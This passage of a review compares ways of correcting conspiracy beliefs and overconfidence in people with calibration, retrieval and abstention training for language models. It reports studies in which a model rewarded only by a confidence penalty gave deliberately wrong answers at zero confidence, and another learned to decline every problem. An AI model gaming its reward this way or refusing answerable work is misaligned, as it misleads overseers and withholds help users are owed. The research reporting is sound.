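A harder test is an event so recent that little evidence exists. For *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) recruited believers in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump (472 people) and the September 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk (1,042 people). Belief fell by about 7 points more after a debunking dialogue than after a chat about cats and dogs (0.38 and 0.37 standard deviations in the two studies,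 respectively). When almost nothing was known about Trump's attacker, the model relied less on facts and more on urging caution and asking questions.

A third group read a reminder about accuracy followed by a fixed list of 15 checked facts. Their belief fell by only about 1 point more than in the group that chatted about pets. The dialogue may have worked better because it addressed each person's own reasons.

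In 34 conversations, the model wrongly claimed that Kirk had not been murdered. A model that relies only on its training can't know about later events. Retrieval addresses this by searching a collection of documents, adding relevant passages to the prompt, and having the model answer from them. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends retrieval for medicine, partly because a system can decline to answer when it finds no supporting evidence.

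Retrieval reduces invented answers but doesn't eliminate them. In 2024, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested commercial legal research tools that use it. Two hallucinated on about 17% of questions and another on 33%, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without retrieval. The tools may have used different models, so retrieval may not explain the whole difference. One of the two better tools also gave incomplete answers, including refusals, to more than 60% of questions.

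Dialogue and retrieval both help by adding evidence, but people and models tend to misuse that evidence in opposite ways. A conspiracy believer may dismiss a genuine document as a forgery, while a model may accept a misleading one because it is in the prompt, as Gao and colleagues' models sometimes did.

### What caution costs

A low error rate doesn't show how many correct answers were lost to caution. *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy* (2025) asks models each question about a medical image 15 times, discards questions on which the answers vary too much, and recalculates accuracy on the rest. The recalculated accuracy is useful to a radiologist only alongside the number of correct answers the filter discarded. That number can be large, as it was for GPT-6.1 Sol when Liu imposed a stricter statistical standard.

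In people, the corresponding risk is general distrust. Swami and colleagues didn't ask participants about any non-conspiratorial explanations, so even if their method had worked, it could have made people more sceptical of everything. The debunking dialogues probably don't have this effect, but the evidence is weak. Among the 1.2% of participants who named a real conspiracy, such as the CIA's MK-Ultra experiments, belief rose by 6.5 points, with a margin of error of about 46 points.

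In *Fighting fire with fire*, Biddlestone, Green and colleagues (2025) tried to protect people from conspiracy theories about vaccines and climate change by telling them the theories might be part of a plot to mislead the public. This didn't reduce belief in the original theories, but it did increase belief in the suggested plot. Whether that is harmful depends on whether the plot is real, and some organisations do spread false claims deliberately.

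The same persuasive skill can also promote a false theory. Costello and colleagues note that earlier work has shown that models can increase belief in well-known conspiracy theories. The value of a debunking dialogue therefore depends on the quality of the evidence the model presents. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims from the 2024 dialogues as true and one as misleading, but those claims concerned events that people had investigated at length.

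| Method for people | Effect on people | Nearest method for models | Effect on models | Same thing changed? | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considering the opposite | Two-rule prompt raises first-time rule discovery from about 20% to over 60% | Prompts for counterexamples | Rule discovery rises from 42% to 56% with reasoning, mixed results without | Yes, on rule discovery | Good for people, moderate for models |
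| Accuracy reminders | 10% less willingness to share false headlines | Instructions to abstain | Fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones | Partly | Good for people, though the effect is small; moderate for models |
| Encouraging analytic thinking | No effect in large replications | Chain of thought | Rule discovery rises from 21% to 32% in three models | No | Poor for people, good for models on problems they can work out |
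| Training against jumping to conclusions | Symptoms fall by about 0.5 standard deviations, biases by less than 0.2 | Semantic entropy | AUROC of 79% in 2024, 59% to 66% on newer models | No, because repeated answers add no outside evidence | Moderate for patients; moderate for models' inconsistent errors, poor for consistent ones |
| Debunking dialogue | Belief falls by 12 to 17 points, or about 7 for recent events | Retrieval of sources | Fewer invented answers, but some remain | Yes, both add evidence | Strong for people, moderate for models |

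## Can models be trained in calibration and resistance as people are?

Feedback on stated confidence makes both people and small language models better calibrated, meaning their confidence comes closer to the share of their answers that are right. In both, much of the improvement can disappear on unfamiliar subjects. People and models trained to reject more false claims may also start rejecting true ones.

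### How people learn to state their confidence

Weather forecasters are the usual example of well-calibrated people. In the 1970s, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that when American forecasters gave a 70% chance of rain, it rained about 70% of the time. Forecasters make similar predictions every day and soon see whether they were right. Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, note that racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players, who also get prompt feedback, are well calibrated too.

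Psychologists have tried to produce the same skill faster. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, gave people 11 sessions of 200 probability judgements, with detailed feedback after each session. Calibration improved considerably, but almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The skill carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A second experiment with only three sessions had similar results.

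The largest test came from forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011. Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and colleagues recruited thousands of volunteers to predict events such as elections and wars. They scored forecasts with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. In its simplest form, it is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

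Some of the volunteers took a course of less than an hour on reasoning with probabilities. Over four years, their Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than those of untrained forecasters. Mellers and colleagues reported in 2014 that training improved both calibration and the ability to tell events that would happen from events that wouldn't. Every question was about a new event, so the skill carried over to new questions, but nearly all the questions concerned world affairs.

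Calibration training can improve one kind of judgment while making another worse. Kelly and Mandel tested a commercial course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. Before and after it, the analysts judged 20 true-or-false statements about city populations and gave 20 ranges that they were 90% sure contained a city's population. At first, they were overconfident in their ranges, which were far too narrow, but underconfident about the statements. After the course, they were less confident on both tasks. This greatly improved their ranges (by about one standard deviation) but made them more underconfident about the statements.

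Averaged over the two tasks, overconfidence fell from 21 percentage points to 1, but the figures imply that the analysts were still more than 10 points overconfident on one task and more than 10 points underconfident on the other. Analysts' improvement on one task was also unrelated to their improvement on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course lowered confidence instead of teaching analysts to judge when they were right. The study had no untrained control group, but practice alone seems unlikely to have produced opposite results on the two tasks.

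The effect of training also depends on the type of feedback. Benson and Önkal found in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* that people became better calibrated when they learned how their earlier probabilities compared with the outcomes. In another experiment, feedback of this kind reduced overconfidence but did not help people tell likely events from unlikely ones. Information about the subject helped them make that distinction but also made them more overconfident.

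### Rewarding a model for honest confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, which gives a model no reason to admit doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence after each answer and subtracted a Brier penalty from the reward:

reward = correctness − (stated confidence − correctness)²

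Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states a confidence of q. The reward is 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong, so on average it is:

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term, (q − p)², is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise. The best stated confidence is therefore p, and the expected reward is then p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer that is most likely to be right. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right:

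| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The reward for correctness and the Brier penalty need the right balance. With only the penalty, a model could give an answer it knows is wrong, state zero confidence and receive no penalty. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a small Qwen model this way, and it got almost every question wrong. When they kept the reward for correctness but doubled the penalty, a deliberate error scored better on average than a real attempt whenever the chance of being right was below 50%. On questions about supplied text, training for correctness alone gave 63% accuracy on easy questions and 21%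 on hard ones, while the doubled penalty gave 53% and 10%. With Damani and colleagues' balance, accuracy barely changed.

This reward still favours a guess over "I don't know", since even a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns slightly more than nothing. But the model earns the most reward by labelling that guess as 5% likely, so users can discard answers below their chosen confidence threshold.

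Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets, including trivia, mathematics and science. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and guessing scores 50%.

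| | Before training | Reward for correctness only | Brier penalty added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, HotpotQA | 40% | 63% | 62% |
| Calibration error, HotpotQA | 53 points | 37 points | 3 points |
| AUROC, HotpotQA | 54% | 50% | 69% |
| Accuracy, other sets | 53% | 54% | 56% |
| Calibration error, other sets | 40 points | 46 points | 21 points |
| AUROC, other sets | 54% | 50% | 68% |

The rise in AUROC means that the model's confidence became better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, even on the other sets. The model didn't just become less confident overall, as the analysts seem to have done. But its confidence on those sets was still off by 21 points on average. Training it on mathematics instead gave an error of 25 points on other subjects and raised AUROC only from 53% to 60%.

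### Do later versions transfer better?

Several groups tried to improve on this reward in 2026, partly because it can lower accuracy in practice. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved 59% of mathematics problems after training for correctness alone but only 52% after training with Damani and colleagues' reward. The proof shows which behaviour earns the most reward, but it can't guarantee that training will produce that behaviour.

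Lee and Lee's method asks the model to rate its confidence in its reasoning and in its answer separately. It penalises a mismatch between the two ratings when the answer is right, and penalises high confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. The method recovered part of the lost accuracy (57%) and reduced the calibration error on other subjects from 28 to 19 points. But AUROC on those subjects stayed at 64%, so the model was no better at spotting its own errors.

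The extra penalties may explain this, because they encourage a model to understate its confidence. If they had the same weight as the original Brier penalty, a model would do best to state 40% confidence in an answer with a 50% chance of being right. The improvement on new subjects therefore looks partly like what happened to the intelligence analysts. A Qwen3 model did improve slightly on both measures.

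Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, identify another obstacle, which is that models rarely express low confidence to begin with. Before training, the three models they examined gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers. Reinforcement learning strengthens the highly rewarded answers among those a model produces, so a model that almost never gives its confidence as 20% rarely learns when 20% would be right.

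They conclude from their training curves that Damani and colleagues' reward improves calibration but doesn't help a model tell right answers from wrong ones. In their final tests, however, the model did get better at telling them apart. On mathematics, AUROC rose from 72% in the original Qwen3-8B to 82% after training with that reward, and on other subjects it rose from 66% to 69%.

Their remedy is to fine-tune the model, before reinforcement learning, on its own answers paired with confidence ratings spread evenly over the whole scale. Each rating averages two numbers: the share of the model's attempts at that question that were right, and a score for the attempt itself, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. This step reduced the calibration error after reinforcement learning from 14 to 9 points on mathematics and from 31 to 18 on other subjects, and raised accuracy slightly.

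*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) describes another successor, DCPO, and reports that it improved calibration in Llama and Qwen models without lowering accuracy. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, DCPO had a lower calibration error on mathematics than Damani and colleagues' reward (12 points versus 14) but was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 78% versus 82%). On other subjects, it was slightly worse on both measures.

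There may be no general sense of confidence that training could improve. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal confidence signals carried over between similar sets of questions, but not reliably between factual recall, logic and mathematics. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's volunteers likewise improved on some related tasks but not others.

### Learning to decline

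A more direct approach is to reward a model for declining. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 1 point for success, 0 for an error and c, a value between 0 and 1, for a safe alternative such as "I don't know". In principle, a model should then attempt a question only when its chance of success is above c.

Ordinary reinforcement learning often failed to produce this behaviour. With c at 0.4, a small Qwen model learned to decline every training problem. Once a model declines almost everything, it has almost no successes for training to strengthen. Arora and colleagues therefore trained their models to maximise a different quantity:

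(1 − c) × log(chance of success) + c × log(chance of avoiding an error)

The logarithm falls ever more steeply as the chance of success approaches zero, so the pressure to solve problems doesn't fade, but it also means the ideal model never becomes completely cautious. If c is 0.8 and an attempt has a 10% chance of success, the model maximises the formula by attempting the question about 22% of the time, although always declining would score best under the original points.

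They trained one model, based on Qwen3-4B, to follow five levels of caution. The least cautious prompt was to always attempt an answer, and the most cautious was to "be quite careful and avoid guessing". On AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and right answers by 3.1 percentage points. That is a good trade, but the model had solved at most 21% of the problems, so it lost at least one in seven of its right answers. Many AIME problems are also far too hard for a model of this size, which probably makes them easier to recognise as hopeless.

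In Minesweeper, where one wrong move ends the game, rewarding caution even helped the model win. When only winning earned a reward, the model hit a mine in 17% of games and won 67%. When it also earned half a point for avoiding mines without winning, it hit a mine in 6% and won 77%. Both cases used the same starting model and type of puzzle, so the difference came from the rewards rather than the original training text. This supports the explanation that models over-claim because of their incentives, although a risky move in a game is not the same as an invented fact.

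Arora and colleagues tested whether caution learned on mathematics carries over to other subjects by running the mathematics model on AbstentionBench, which includes unanswerable questions in fields such as history and medicine. More cautious prompts made the model decline more often, and its F1 score rose from 0.47 to 0.68, compared with 0.59 for a standard Qwen model of the same size. F1 combines the share of refusals that were justified with the share of unanswerable questions the model declined. But if half the questions in a set were unanswerable, a model that declined everything would score 0.67. The improvement could therefore come largely from declining more often, without better judgement about when to decline.

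In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) found no consistent gains from reinforcement learning in Qwen3-14B on factual questions. A separate component that decided which answers to release worked better. On trivia, it raised the share of questions answered from 20% to 31% and lowered the error rate among those answers from 23% to 14.5%, which means about 11 more right answers per 100 questions and roughly the same number of wrong ones. On another set of factual questions, though, declining every question would still have scored higher. The policy that Nguyen and colleagues built on the commit-abstain circuit also worked without retraining the model.

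Other results on transfer are mixed. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that training improved refusals on two sets of unanswerable questions the model had never seen. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on example refusals transferred poorly to new subjects, and other work in which fine-tuning made models worse at declining. Most of these experiments on confidence and declining used open models with at most 14 billion parameters, so the best models of late 2026 may respond differently.

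### Inoculation against false claims

Psychological inoculation tries to prepare people for a misleading argument before they meet it. In the 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire gave people a weak version of an argument together with its rebuttal, and compared this to a vaccine, in which a weakened dose builds resistance. In 2017, Daniel Jolley and Karen Douglas found that arguments against vaccine conspiracy theories protected people's willingness to vaccinate a fictional child only if the arguments came before the theories.

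Jon Roozenbeek, Sander van der Linden and colleagues teach people about manipulation techniques instead of rebutting particular claims. In their game *Bad News*, players pose as producers of fake news. They have also made short videos about techniques such as scapegoating and false choices. In 2022, they reported that showing the videos as YouTube ads improved viewers' recognition of the techniques by about 5%.

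Critics have asked whether such training improves discernment (higher sensitivity, in signal detection terms) or just makes people suspicious of everything (a shifted criterion). Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed experiments on *Bad News* and a similar game in 2023, and found that players mostly became more willing to call items false, whether or not they were. A 2025 meta-analysis by Almog Simchon and colleagues, including van der Linden, covered 33 experiments with about 37,000 participants and found that inoculation improved discernment without making people more suspicious overall. Both findings could be right, because the meta-analysis also covered methods other than games. The larger body of evidence favours a modest improvement in discernment, though the case is weakest for games.

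The closest equivalent for models is training on questions with false premises, such as how many eyes the sun has. Shengding Hu and colleagues reported in 2023 that a few hundred examples were enough to teach language models of the time to challenge such premises, but they also had to mix in ordinary questions so that the models would keep answering those well. Resistance to persuasion involves a similar trade-off. Elias Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained only to resist persuasion became worse at accepting valid corrections, while models trained on conversations that called for resistance and others that called for acceptance could do both. Inoculation for people could similarly include true claims that look suspicious.

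"Inoculation prompting", a machine-learning technique from 2025, shares the name but works differently. Suppose a developer trains a model on replies that are in Spanish and in capital letters, but wants it to learn only the capitals. Daniel Tan (not the Tan who studied confidence rewards) and colleagues added an instruction during training saying that the model always speaks Spanish. When they removed the instruction after training, the model replied in capitals but in English. The instruction had already prompted the model to use Spanish during training, so training did less to make Spanish its default.

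Psychological inoculation exposes people to a weak dose of manipulation so that they can recognise and reject it later. Inoculation prompting requests the unwanted behaviour during training so that the model associates that behaviour with the request. The model doesn't learn to spot or refute anything, and the behaviour can return if a later prompt resembles the training instruction.

### Which methods work best against conspiracy beliefs?

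O'Mahony and colleagues' 2023 review compared many of the human methods. The largest effect came from a three-month university course on telling science from pseudoscience. Inoculation had medium effects, while arguing against a theory after people had met it generally did little. The review came out before the debunking dialogues with GPT-4 Turbo and the failed replications of analytic priming, and both change the ranking:

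| Method | Effect on conspiracy belief | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Long course on pseudoscience | Largest in the review | Students chose their courses, so the groups may have differed |
| Personalised debunking dialogue | 0.8 to 1.15 standard deviations, or about 0.4 for recent events | Depends on good evidence being available |
| Inoculation before exposure | Medium in the review | Few studies of conspiracy beliefs |
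| General counterarguments after exposure | Small or none | Studies used very different arguments |
| Indirect priming of analytic thinking | 0.3 to 0.5 in early work, none in larger replications | The priming didn't make people more analytic |

The course and the dialogues have the best results, and both give people detailed reasons to doubt particular claims. The evidence for the dialogues is much stronger, because the researchers assigned people to them at random. A course is also harder to give to people who don't want it.

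### Where the comparison ends

Researchers can add or suppress a feature inside a model while it generates text, as in the steering experiments on illusory patterns. Interventions this specific aren't possible in people. Even a drug such as levodopa acts on many brain processes at once.

Developers can also give a model far more feedback than any person could get. In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's longer programme, each person made 2,200 judgements. Damani and colleagues trained on 20,000 questions with 32 attempts at each, or 640,000 graded answers. They could also start from the same model each time and change only the reward and its instructions, whereas nobody can return a person to their state before training.

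Unlike model training, the human methods depend on willing participants. A believer has to enrol in the course, play the game or keep talking to the chatbot, and those with the most to lose by changing their minds may be the least likely to take part. Debunking dialogues worked less well for people who distrusted institutions or to whom the theory was especially important. A developer doesn't need to win a model's trust before changing its weights, and a model has no reputation to protect or friends who would reject it for changing its answer. A prompt can make it write like a loyal member of a conspiracy group, but the effect needn't last beyond the conversation.
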